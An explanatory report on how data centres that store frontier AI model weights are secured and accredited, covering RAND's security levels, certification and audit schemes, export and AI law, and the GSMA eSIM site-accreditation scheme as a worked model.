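# Security accreditation of data centres that store frontier model weights

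## What are model weights, and what does it mean to accredit a site?

A frontier AI model is one at least as capable as the best models of its time. It exists as a set of files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model, so the security of the buildings that hold them has become a concern for developers and governments. One established way to address such a concern is accreditation, in which a responsible body examines a site against a written standard and formally records that the site meets it. US intelligence agencies accredit the rooms where staff handle some of their most sensitive material, and the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, runs a scheme for suppliers' sites, though neither arrangement was created with AI in mind.

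### Weights and checkpoints

A large language model turns its input into an output by passing it through a long series of matrices. The weights are the numbers in those matrices, which training adjusts over a very large body of text until the model predicts well. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND. The report uses "weights" to mean every parameter that a model learns, including the additive constants that engineers call biases.

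A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the training software saves at intervals so that a crashed run can resume from the last save. It usually also contains data that only the training software needs, such as running statistics for each weight, which makes it larger than the weights alone. A thief can discard this data. A checkpoint from late in a run is close to the finished model and may predate the safety training that a developer adds before release.

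Copying the weights is enough to steal a model because they embody nearly everything that was expensive to produce. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since superseded. Someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. Many employees have to know the architecture, which is the model's structure before training, and a thief might infer it from the weights. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An individual would struggle to get enough of it, since a very large model needs a rack of specialised chips to hold it in memory, but a company or a state would have little difficulty. The developer's monitoring and usage limits would not apply to the stolen copy.

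The size of the file follows from the number of weights and the space that each one takes. For a model with one trillion weights at two bytes each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

Two terabytes fits on a single portable drive, and a network link of 10 gigabits per second could transfer it in about 27 minutes at full speed. A thief may not need all of it. RAND notes that models still perform decently with each weight cut to four bits (half a byte), which would shrink the same model to 0.5 terabytes, and that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be dangerous on its own. It advises defenders to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one. The file's size still helps defenders if they limit how fast data can be sent out. RAND suggests, among other measures, a server that can send no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that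 rate, sending 0.5 terabytes would take more than 140 years.

### Where the copies sit

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion RAND report on research know-how, observes that weights exist as concrete files in well-defined locations, whereas know-how also exists in conversations and in people's heads. This makes it plausible to protect weights by checking sites, though there are usually several to check. RAND's 2024 report lists five environments that need protection: training, research on the trained model, internal use by the developer, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and installations where a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises. The list does not include backup as a separate environment, though a backup of a checkpoint is as useful to a thief as any other copy.

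Copies of the weights also do not always stay where they are supposed to be. RAND acknowledges that researchers may copy weights to another server for convenience and leave copies that nobody tracks. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, said some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to do this less. Even one stray copy matters a great deal, because a thief will target the least protected copy.

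Marlow, a developer invented for this example, trains one frontier model, sells access to it, and works from four sites. At site A, it rents space, power and cooling in another company's data centre, which is called colocation. Site B is a cloud region, a group of data centres that a cloud provider sells as one location.

| Site | What happens there | Who owns the building | Who owns the machines | Who owns the weights |
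|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a hall in a colocation building | Marlow trains its models and stores the weights | Colocation company | Marlow | Marlow |
| B: a cloud region | The model answers customers' requests | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Marlow |
| C: an office | Marlow's staff administer the systems at A | Office landlord | Marlow | Marlow, but no copy should be here |
| D: a backup store | Checkpoints from A wait in case of disaster | Storage company | Storage company | Marlow |

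Marlow owns all the weights but none of the buildings. At A it controls the machines but depends on the colocation company for the outer doors, the guards and the power. At B it controls neither the machines nor the building. Site C holds no weights if everyone follows the rules, but an administrator there may have enough privilege over A's machines to copy the weights remotely. D looks like the simplest of the four because checkpoints can stay encrypted the whole time they are in storage, and the storage company never needs the key. The machines at B ordinarily have to decrypt the weights to use them. If Marlow keeps the key to D's checkpoints at A or C, D's security depends partly on the security of that site.

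### How strong an attacker?

Whether any of these sites is secure depends on who is trying to get in. RAND's answer is a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a class of attacker that RAND defines by people, time and money. (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues relabel them WSL1 to WSL5, to keep them apart from a new set for know-how.)

| Level | Attacker that the system should withstand | Rough scale of one operation |
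|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far less money but real access |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
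| SL5 | The most capable states, in the few operations they care about most | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacker specified for its level (for SL2 and SL4, most of that attacker's operations), while SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system can do so. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, argued in a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the top priority operations of the most capable states. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed informally, based on private conversations, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well below that. Her guess is now well over a year old.

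For each level, RAND also describes a benchmark, which lists the measures it estimates are the minimum for reaching that level. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off laptops, and guards admit only authorised people to the data centre. Storing weights with a standard cloud provider automatically meets the requirement for guarded access. At SL3, every route from a public space to the machines passes at least two locked or staffed barriers. SL3 has two independent layers of defence, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight. At SL5, stored weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use.

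RAND says its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", although people do speak of an "SL3 data centre". The report appoints no assessor and sets up no certificate. Where RAND points to existing government standards, as it does at SL3, it calls for their security measures but says it does not mean to import their compliance process. (The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which takes its name from the top level, is a separate effort.) The levels also describe a whole system. Much of the SL2 benchmark concerns passwords, staff training, suppliers and software updates, which an inspector walking around site A would never see. So A could pass every physical item while Marlow as a whole failed to meet SL2.

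The scale is based on expert judgement, drawn from interviews with about thirty specialists in security and AI. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Anyone who wanted to turn the upper levels into an auditable standard would face the same disagreement.

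### Five findings that people confuse

If Marlow tells a customer that its sites are "accredited", the customer could reasonably interpret this in at least five ways, and a different body is responsible for each type of accreditation.

**Certification of a site.** An independent certification body examines site A against the rules of a scheme and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) is the vocabulary that the two main international standards bodies publish for this work. It distinguishes the certifier from the scheme owner, who develops and maintains the rules, although one organisation can be both. The certifier must be a third party, independent of whoever provides the thing being examined and with no interest in using it. Marlow's own inspection of the colocation company does not qualify because Marlow is a customer, and ISO/IEC would class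 it as a second-party activity. An inspection by a consultant whom the colocation company hires and controls is a first-party activity.

Readers of a certificate also need to check what it covers. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) gives the example of ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for information security management. An auditor who certifies against it judges how an organisation manages its security, not whether the walls and locks at A would stop an intruder, even if the certificate lists A's address.

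**Accreditation of the auditors.** Somebody has to check the certifiers, and in the ISO/IEC vocabulary this, and only this, is accreditation. Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure association, reproduces the definition: an attestation that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. An accreditation body makes the finding. Its authority may come from government, but ISO/IEC notes that it can also rest on contracts, on a scheme owner or simply on acceptance in the market. Under this usage a data centre can never be accredited. The colocation company may advertise an "accredited certificate" for A, and the adjective then describes the firm that issued it. RAND uses the word in a similar way when its SL2 benchmark calls for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, by an accredited outside organisation. (The IAF,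 long the international association of accreditation bodies, ceased operations on 1 January 2026 and refers readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.)

**Government accreditation of a facility.** US intelligence agencies also use "accreditation" for a finding about the room itself. ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive from the office that oversees those agencies, requires them to keep certain intelligence material in an accredited facility, or SCIF. The head of the agency, or a single named Accrediting Official, makes the decision. ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016) sets out what the resulting letter must contain, including the type of facility, the effective date and any waivers approved by the agency head or an official other than the Accrediting Official.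 The 2010 directive covers intelligence material, but someone might adapt it for commercial weights such as Marlow's. RAND already draws on it to some extent, since its SL5 benchmark is protection equivalent to that of such intelligence material.

**Authorisation of an information system.** A secure room can contain a badly configured computer, so the US government approves the computer separately from the room. A senior federal official, the Authorizing Official, reviews the evidence about a system and accepts in writing the risk of operating it. Under the ODNI standard, an agency that wants to share another's SCIF needs an agreement between the two Accrediting Officials. If it also wants to use the host's computers, it needs approval from the host system's Authorizing Official as well. Marlow would be most likely to encounter this kind of finding at B, because the US government runs a programme,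 FedRAMP, for authorising cloud services. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes compliance with FedRAMP's "High" standards. Authorisation of the provider's cloud service would not establish whether the software that Marlow runs on it is safe.

US usage does not separate even these. An ODNI glossary defines accreditation as the "formal certification" that a facility, a designated area or an information system meets the required standards, so one definition covers three of the five findings.

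The most common **auditor's attestation report** in the cloud industry is the SOC 2 report. An accountancy firm examines a service provider's controls against criteria that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes, and gives its professional opinion on them. One type of report covers the controls on a single date, and another covers how they worked over a period of months. Gaia-X's *Certification* repeats the ISO/IEC definition of certification as a kind of third-party attestation, so an ISO auditor would call a certificate an attestation, but an accountant would not call an attestation report a certificate. The accountant's distinction matters because the storage company at D could give Marlow a report listing several controls that failed during the period, and still truthfully say that it "has a SOC 2". Marlow would have to read the auditor's opinion and the exceptions,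 and decide whether they were acceptable for a building that holds its checkpoints.

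## Which accreditations do sites holding frontier weights have today, and does any law require them?

As of late 2026, no publicly known scheme issues a certificate specifically for storing frontier weights. Developers and the companies that host their models hold general security certificates and audit reports, most often ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. These usually cover products or services, and rarely let an outsider work out which building holds a particular copy of the weights. Several governments have written rules that concern weights or AI data centres. The rules described below require an export licence, an adequate level of security or a published policy, and none of those in force appears to require a certificate for the site.

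### Work towards a certificate for weights

In the summer of 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, was still developing standards for secure AI data centres, and in July it held a two-day online workshop as part of that work. The agenda listed talks by a RAND speaker on an "SL3 Standard", by Thiergart on a set of SL5 requirements, and by a speaker from CAISI, NIST's AI centre, on a framework of data centre security standards (NIST, 2026). This work is under way partly because the sites differ from ordinary data centres. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes sites that train frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure, because they concentrate so much value in one place and attract capable state attackers.

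Some drafts are already public. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of a standard for sites that might be targeted by the most capable states. A NIST draft identifies the main threats to AI data centres and gives basic recommendations. The law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that the NIST draft divides responsibility between data centre operators, their tenants and the owners of the models, but focuses mostly on the operators. The European telecoms standards body ETSI has issued a specification that includes protecting stored AI models, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

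An operator can follow any of these documents but won't receive a certificate for doing so. A government may have accredited a site to hold weights under classified arrangements, or a customer may have paid for a private inspection, and neither would necessarily be public.

### What each standard covers

The credentials that developers and hosts do hold come from several kinds of assessment, and only some of these focus on a building.

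| Standard or programme | What the assessor examines | Who the assessor is |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages information security, for the services and locations in scope | A certification body |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages the AI systems it builds or uses | A certification body |
| SOC 2 | The controls around a service, on one date or over a period | An accountancy firm |
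| FedRAMP | A cloud service as an information system, at Low, Moderate or High | An independent assessor tests it and the US government authorises it |
| US defence cloud authorisation | A cloud service, at an "impact level" that depends on how sensitive the data is | The Defense Information Systems Agency, drawing on an independent assessor's tests |
| ANSI/TIA-942 | A data centre's building, power, cooling, cabling and physical security | Private audit firms |
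| EN 50600 | Similar features of a data centre, under a European standard | Certification bodies |

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not usually show which physical controls an organisation chose or how demanding they are. The standard lists 93 controls, 14 of which concern physical matters such as perimeters and entry. The organisation decides which controls it needs and records its choices in a "statement of applicability". The certification body then checks that the organisation runs the resulting system properly. The certificate typically cites the statement by version and date without reproducing it.

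The two building standards, ANSI/TIA-942 and EN 50600, are closer to what most people would expect a site accreditation to be. TIA, the US telecoms trade association that publishes ANSI/TIA-942, lists the standard's subjects in *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards* as power, cooling, telecommunications, fire protection, physical security, safety, monitoring and surveillance. EN 50600 covers similar ground and sorts the areas of a site into protection classes. At Marlow's site A, an auditor working to either standard would check the colocation company's doors and generators, but not who can log in to Marlow's machines. TIA recommends its standard for AI data centres but names no AI site that holds a certificate. No public certificate under either standard appears to identify a building as holding frontier weights.

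Assessors for FedRAMP and the defence authorisations consider the physical protection of the data centres behind a cloud service as one part of a much larger set of controls. The defence levels rise with the sensitivity of the data, with Level 5 for sensitive unclassified material and Level 6 for material classified up to Secret. In June 2025, Anthropic announced that government customers could use its Claude models through Bedrock, an Amazon cloud service, for work at FedRAMP High and at defence levels 4 and 5. That approval covers one service in particular cloud regions, not the other places where Anthropic keeps the same weights.

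### What developers hold

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table dated 28 July, covers eight products for businesses and other organisations. Six, including ChatGPT Enterprise and the API that lets other companies use OpenAI's models, are covered by SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a related privacy standard, ISO/IEC 27701. The other two are each covered by two of the three. OpenAI also sells two versions for government, which have FedRAMP status at Low and Moderate. RAND's SL4 benchmark requires FedRAMP High.

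Some of the documents behind the table are easier to obtain than others. On its *Trust Portal*, OpenAI offers its latest SOC 2 report, for July 2025 to June 2026, to users with an account. Its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is public, and OpenAI describes the certificate as covering the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The company also says that an independent auditor has evaluated the infrastructure that supports its business products.

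OpenAI's table organises this information by product rather than by address, and includes only products it sells. A checkpoint from an unfinished training run is not part of any product, so a customer cannot tell from the public information whether an auditor's scope included the machines that hold it. It may have, since one management system can cover a whole company.

Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 for its commercial products, also without naming sites. It identifies its ISO/IEC 42001 certifier as Schellman, an American firm, and says that the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman. The certificate concerns how Anthropic manages AI, a broader subject than whether a thief could copy the weights.

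### What their hosts hold

The large cloud providers publish more about locations, though not enough to find a building. *ISO/IEC 27001:2022*, an FAQ page from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, describes the company's certificate as covering its security management process over a specified set of services and data centres, and states that customers do not become certified by association. AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified* lists Bedrock among the services in scope in June 2026, except for Bedrock's marketplace for additional models.

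The certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2023) issued to AWS lists the main data centres by cloud region, such as "US East (Northern Virginia)", and smaller sites by city. EY CertifyPoint warns that it assesses only a sample, and that the certificate gives no assurance about how AWS actually performs against the standard. AWS has since renewed its certification and reports that a later audit added a region in Taipei.

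Certificates for AWS's competitors are similar. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024) for Microsoft, which ran until June 2026, covered Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft's customers use OpenAI's models. It lists a place for each region, such as Stavanger for "Norway West". EY CertifyPoint (2024) has certified Google against ISO/IEC 27017, a set of controls for cloud services. If Marlow's site B belonged to one of these providers, Marlow could check that the site's region was in scope, but it could not tell from a list of regions whether the auditors had visited the building that runs its model.

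Colocation companies' certificates identify sites much more precisely. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* for Equinix, a large colocation company, is 29 pages long and valid until 30 December 2026. It lists a street address for each data centre and sometimes a floor, with separate entries for the fifth, sixth and eighth floors of one Chicago address. The certified activities include renting out space, connecting customers to one another, and "Smart Hands", in which Equinix technicians work on customers' equipment. If Marlow rented site A from such a company, it could look up the exact hall. But the certificate covers how the colocation company manages its own services, and Marlow would still be responsible for the machines that hold its weights. Equinix's certificate does not identify any building as holding frontier weights.

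Specialist AI cloud companies disclose much the same things as the developers. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, lists SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and two related cloud standards, and provides the detailed reports on request. In an article about its security, CoreWeave links its SOC 2 report to two named services, one that rents out whole machines and another that manages customers' software on them. CoreWeave rents some of its data centre space, and says it requires its colocation providers to adhere to SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 throughout their contracts. The security of weights on its machines might therefore depend on audits of two companies, and the weights' developer may have a contract with only one of them.

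A smaller example is DCAI, the Danish Centre for AI Innovation, which has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and has completed audits of its cybersecurity and privacy controls under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. DCAI says the certificate covers its data centre environment and its internal processes. It describes the certifier only as an independent firm, so a customer would have to ask who it is to check its accreditation.

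### US export controls

For about two years, US export rules had something close to a government security approval for foreign AI data centres. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, opened its validated end user (VEU) programme to data centres. An approved operator could receive advanced chips without its suppliers seeking a licence for each shipment. Applicants had to disclose their customers, access restrictions and cybersecurity, and accept on-site inspections by US officials, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. BIS could also attach conditions to an approval, such as new physical and logical security requirements, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. The main aim was to stop American technology from being diverted, above all to China. Under the BIS regulations, a committee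 of officials approved the end user rather than certifying a building.

In January 2025, BIS extended its controls to weights through a rule that became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) to any destination, with some exceptions, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). BIS also split the data centre programme into two types of approval. A "universal" approval would let a company from the US or certain allied countries build data centres across most of the world, while a "national" approval would cover specified locations up to a specified size. The split reflected how one company may own a data centre while others guard it, own the machines or secure the software, much as at Marlow's site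 A.

The rule's guidelines asked applicants for security plans and evidence, but their opening terms did not require an independent certificate. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the guidelines, calls for a credible plan to meet "established physical, cyber, and personnel security standards", or a record of having met them. According to JD Supra (2025), BIS delayed until January 2026 the three paragraphs that set out baseline security obligations.

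Eight months before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. But it left the text in the regulations until it released a replacement in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the replacement removed both the control on weights and the data centre VEU authorisation. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also reports the end of the VEU programme. Older guides that present the January 2025 conditions as a current US requirement for storing weights are therefore out of date.

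The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is mainly about who uses the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to or for a company with its headquarters in China or another restricted country. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, counts for about 15,800 units:

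12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Linked data centres that share work count together. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and to treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign. These checks differ from a security assessment because a data centre could know who its customers are and still have poor locks. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

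For sites in the Gulf, the US government has relied heavily on individual approvals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed sales of advanced chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both companies met security and reporting requirements, which its announcement did not describe in detail. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the Emirates, except where a transaction involves only certain preapproved entities, as Holland & Knight note. This preapproval applies to the parties to a sale. It might depend on inspections or building standards, but the public descriptions are not detailed enough to show whether it does.

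### European and state law

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not define "adequate" or require a certificate. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must define a security goal that names the kinds of attacker it intends to stop, put measures in place to meet that goal, and set out both in a framework that it gives to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office supervises compliance, but a company can meet these commitments without accrediting each site.

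Under the final Code, each signatory defines its own security goal, whereas an earlier draft was more specific about the level of attacker to defend against. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy for a hypothetical developer, mainly on the third draft. The developer aims for at least RAND's SL3, and for SL4 or above before it develops a model that could substantially automate AI research. METR concedes that security measures for SL4 and above had yet to be developed.

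California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish information. Its fullest requirements apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The Act does not require an outside audit of the framework or an accredited data centre. If Marlow were a large developer, it could comply without inspecting site D, unless its framework promised an inspection.

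New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It comes into force on 1 January 2027. A 2025 Illinois bill, HB 3506, went further by proposing that large developers hire an outside auditor every year to assess whether they had followed their own safety and security protocols. The audit would examine the company's compliance as a whole, so the auditor might visit a data centre but would not issue a certificate for it.

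### What developers commit to themselves

The California law lets developers write their own frameworks, so its effect depends largely on what they choose to promise. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stronger ASL-3 Security Standard when it released Claude Opus 4. It reported more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which RAND also recommends. These were company-wide commitments under Anthropic's own policy, and it could meet them by changing software and working practices as well as by securing buildings.

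Google DeepMind tied its commitments more directly to RAND's scale. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection broadly in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with chemical or biological weapons, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. RAND's levels have no official assessor, so a developer that targets one must judge for itself whether it has reached it, or hire a consultant to do so. Developers may also interpret a level differently. For example, two could both report SL3 when one had checked every backup store and the other only its main training site.

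## How does a site-based certification scheme work?

The GSMA's Security Accreditation Scheme for Subscription Management (SAS-SM) certifies sites that hold the secret keys and profiles that mobile operators load into phones' embedded SIMs. It does not cover model weights, but it is a useful example because its public rules deal in detail with hosting, remote access and supporting sites, and a scheme for weights would need rules on all three.

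### What SAS-SM protects

An embedded SIM, or eSIM, is a chip that normally stays in a device permanently, so the operator sends the subscription over the network instead of posting a plastic card. The subscription arrives as a profile, a package of files, data and applications that lets the device join the operator's network. Each profile contains a secret key that the operator also holds, and a thief who copied the key could impersonate the customer.

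Operators depend on suppliers to prepare and deliver these profiles securely, much as Marlow depends on the colocation company at site A. According to GSMA (2024), the scheme aims to minimise the risks that suppliers create for operators, and to give suppliers auditable requirements they can use to reassure their customers.

Three documents contain the rules. The Standard, FS.08, lists the assets and threats, and its version 4.1 dates from July 2024. The Methodology, FS.09, describes how audits run, and its version 9.0 dates from December 2023 (GSMA, 2023). The third document, FS.18, contains the detailed requirements and guidance on meeting them. GSMA's *FS.18 SAS Consolidated Security Requirements and Guidelines v9.1* (2023) explains that the guidance helps sites interpret the requirements but does not replace them. GSMA's *SAS SM Certificate Valid* (2026), for a site near Madrid, and GSMA's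 *SAS SM Certificate Kigen UK Limited Dublin Ireland 0627* (2026) both cite a later version of FS.18, version 11.1.

A supplier can seek certification for any of six activities. Five involve preparing profiles, delivering them or managing them once they are on a device. The sixth, "data centre operations and management", covers the computing infrastructure that supports this work, but not management of the eSIM application or its data. It is the closest equivalent to what the colocation company does at A, although it can also include running the servers, which Marlow does itself.

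### Who does what

GSMA owns the scheme. Its staff choose the auditing companies by competitive tender, schedule audits, check the reports and issue the certificates. GSMA had a separate certification body until 2018. Two auditors from different companies carry out each audit and decide whether the site passes. The supplier provides the documents and makes its staff available for interview. It is responsible for compliance even if a subcontractor owns and runs the building. A committee of GSMA staff, GSMA members and auditors maintains the rules.

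The supplier pays GSMA in advance and does not hire the auditors itself, so they have less reason to please the supplier than under ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2, where the company usually chooses and pays its own auditor. The separation is not complete, because an auditing company may already have sold consultancy to the same supplier. In that case GSMA expects to be told, and different people must do the audit.

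Suppliers also help write the rules. A Kigen employee edited the December 2023 change to the Methodology that added a service for managing connected devices, and Kigen's Dublin site is now certified for that service. Suppliers understand the technology well, so it would be hard to write good rules without them.

### From application to certificate

The supplier applies on a form that lists its sites and the activities it wants certified. GSMA recommends applying several months ahead. It tries to schedule the audit within four weeks of the supplier's preferred dates if the supplier applies three months before them, and within eight weeks if the supplier gives only one month's notice.

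The supplier must tell the auditors about every area of the site where anyone might create, store or process sensitive assets. The auditors can also ask the supplier to show that it does not use the other areas for these purposes.

A new site normally goes through two audits. The first, called the "dry audit", takes place before the site handles live customer data. The site's systems, procedures and controls must already be complete, so that it could start work as soon as it received an order and the necessary digital certificate. The auditors assess whether the controls are well designed and test a sample of them. A site that passes receives provisional certification for nine months.

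Provisional certification makes the site eligible for GSMA's digital certificates, which its servers use to prove their identity to eSIMs and other systems. This gives suppliers a reason to take part, although some customers use digital certificates from elsewhere. Model weights have no such mechanism, since a model will run on any suitable machines whether or not the building is certified.

The second, the "wet audit", must take place within nine months of the dry audit, once the site has been in continuous live production for at least four to six weeks. Over two days, the auditors examine how well the controls have worked on live data. They review changes to staff, networks and physical security, and check the records of any keys the site has imported since the dry audit. A site that passes receives full certification, normally for one year at first. The dry and wet audits differ in much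 the same way as Type 1 and Type 2 SOC 2 reports.

### What the auditors inspect

The dry audit for a single type of service takes four and a half days. GSMA's standard agenda has eight half-day segments, and the auditors use the remaining half-day to finish their report.

| Half-day | Subject | Examples of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisation, policy and business continuity | Risk registers, minutes of the security committee, results of continuity tests |
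| 2 | Staff and the handling of information | Screening procedures, sample personnel files, confidentiality agreements |
| 3 | Physical security | Floor plans, visitor records, a tour of the high-security area, settings of the badge and camera systems |
| 4 | Digital certificates and keys | Key management logs, appointment letters for key managers, proof that hardware modules are certified |
| 5 and 6 | Computers and networks | Network diagrams, patching reports, remote access procedures, software development methods |
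| 7 and 8 | The eSIM service and its data | Data flow diagrams, audit logs, backup and destruction procedures |

These subjects follow the structure of GSMA's *FS.18 SAS Consolidated Security Requirements and Guidelines v8.1* (2022), which has eleven groups of requirements. Nine of them appear in the standard SAS-SM audit report, and the other two concern logistics and production.

Auditors can do some of this work off site. When travel restrictions affected the audit of Monty UK Global, the auditors did most of it remotely, but someone still visited the London data centre to assess areas that included physical security and key management (GSMA, 2025).

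The auditors also watch the service operate. For a server that delivers profiles to phones, they agree on two input files containing details such as subscriber identity numbers. The site processes the first file before the audit, generating the secret keys and building the profiles. The auditors then trace that file through the logs and check how the systems protected the sensitive data at each stage. The site processes the second file during the audit. The files contain test data in a dry audit and live data in a wet audit.

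The supplier chooses which processes to demonstrate, although they must be representative. GSMA says the demonstrations "will not deliberately involve any form of system intrusion". At the wet audit, the auditors ask for the site's own penetration testing reports but do not try to break in themselves. A pass therefore means that the documents, interviews and samples satisfied two specialists, which is weaker evidence of security than a capable team trying to break in and failing.

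### Findings, re-audits and appeals

The auditors grade each part of the requirements as compliant, "substantially compliant" or non-compliant. Substantially compliant means the site only just met the standard, and the auditors will expect improvement next time. A single non-compliant finding prevents certification until the site fixes it, so excellent locks cannot make up for poor staff screening.

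Depending on how serious the problems are, the auditors either return to the site for a re-audit or review evidence such as photographs and revised documents from elsewhere. A re-audit must take place within three months. For reviews from elsewhere, GSMA works out the charge with a points system: one point for administration, one for each minor problem and four for each major problem. Up to three points are free, four to six cost half a day of the auditors' time, and more than six cost a full day. For a site with one major and two minor problems:

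1 + 4 + (2 × 1) = 7 points, or one full day

GSMA issues the certificate within 15 business days of a successful audit. The full report goes only to the auditors, the supplier and GSMA, though the supplier may give it to customers. Everyone else has to rely on the certificate, which contains much less information. Monty's certificate, for example, records that the controls were consistent with the requirements "on the audit dates" and lists the activities in scope.

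A supplier that disagrees with the result has 20 business days to appeal. Two auditors from companies that did not carry out the audit review the report and talk to both sides, normally without visiting the site. These auditors come from GSMA's sister scheme for SIM production, so they know the requirements but had no part in the original decision. They aim to rule within another 20 business days, and their decision is final. The supplier pays for the appeal unless it changes the certification decision, in which case GSMA pays.

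A certified site needs a dry and a wet audit for each eSIM service it adds. These audits are usually shorter than the first pair because the auditors have already examined many of the controls that the services share.

### What it costs

The GSMA price guide, *Security Accreditation Scheme (SAS)*, applies to audits from January 2024. A day's work by both auditors costs €4,200 in total for GSMA members and €4,700 for non-members. Each visit to a single site also incurs a charge for one day of travel.

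| Audit | Days on site | Fee for a member | Fee for a non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry audit, one type of service | 4.5 | €23,100 | €25,850 |
| Dry audit, several types | 5 | €25,200 | €28,200 |
| Dry audit, discovery service only (it tells a device where to find its profile) | 4 | €21,000 | €23,500 |
| Wet audit | 2 | €12,600 | €14,100 |

A renewal audit usually costs the same as the dry audit. For a member with one type of service, the fees for reaching full certification are:

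€23,100 + €12,600 = €35,700

The auditors' travel and accommodation add about €4,500 per visit in Europe, bringing the total to about €44,700. A site that performs badly pays more. In one of GSMA's worked examples, a non-member in Europe needs a three-day re-audit and half a day of further review after its dry audit. It pays €58,750 in fees and takes 16 months to become fully certified.

These figures exclude what a supplier spends on guards, equipment and staff to meet the requirements, and that spending could be far higher. Even if an audit of site A took several times as long, the fees would be tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

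### How eSIM keys differ from weights

The Standard classifies assets by the protection they need. Secret keys need all four kinds of protection: confidentiality, integrity, authenticity and availability. Weights would need all four too, because an attacker could sabotage a model as well as copy it. But weights and keys differ greatly in size and in how computers use them.

A SIM's secret key is typically 128 bits, or 16 bytes. The two-terabyte model from the background section is 125 billion times larger:

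2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 16 bytes = 125,000,000,000

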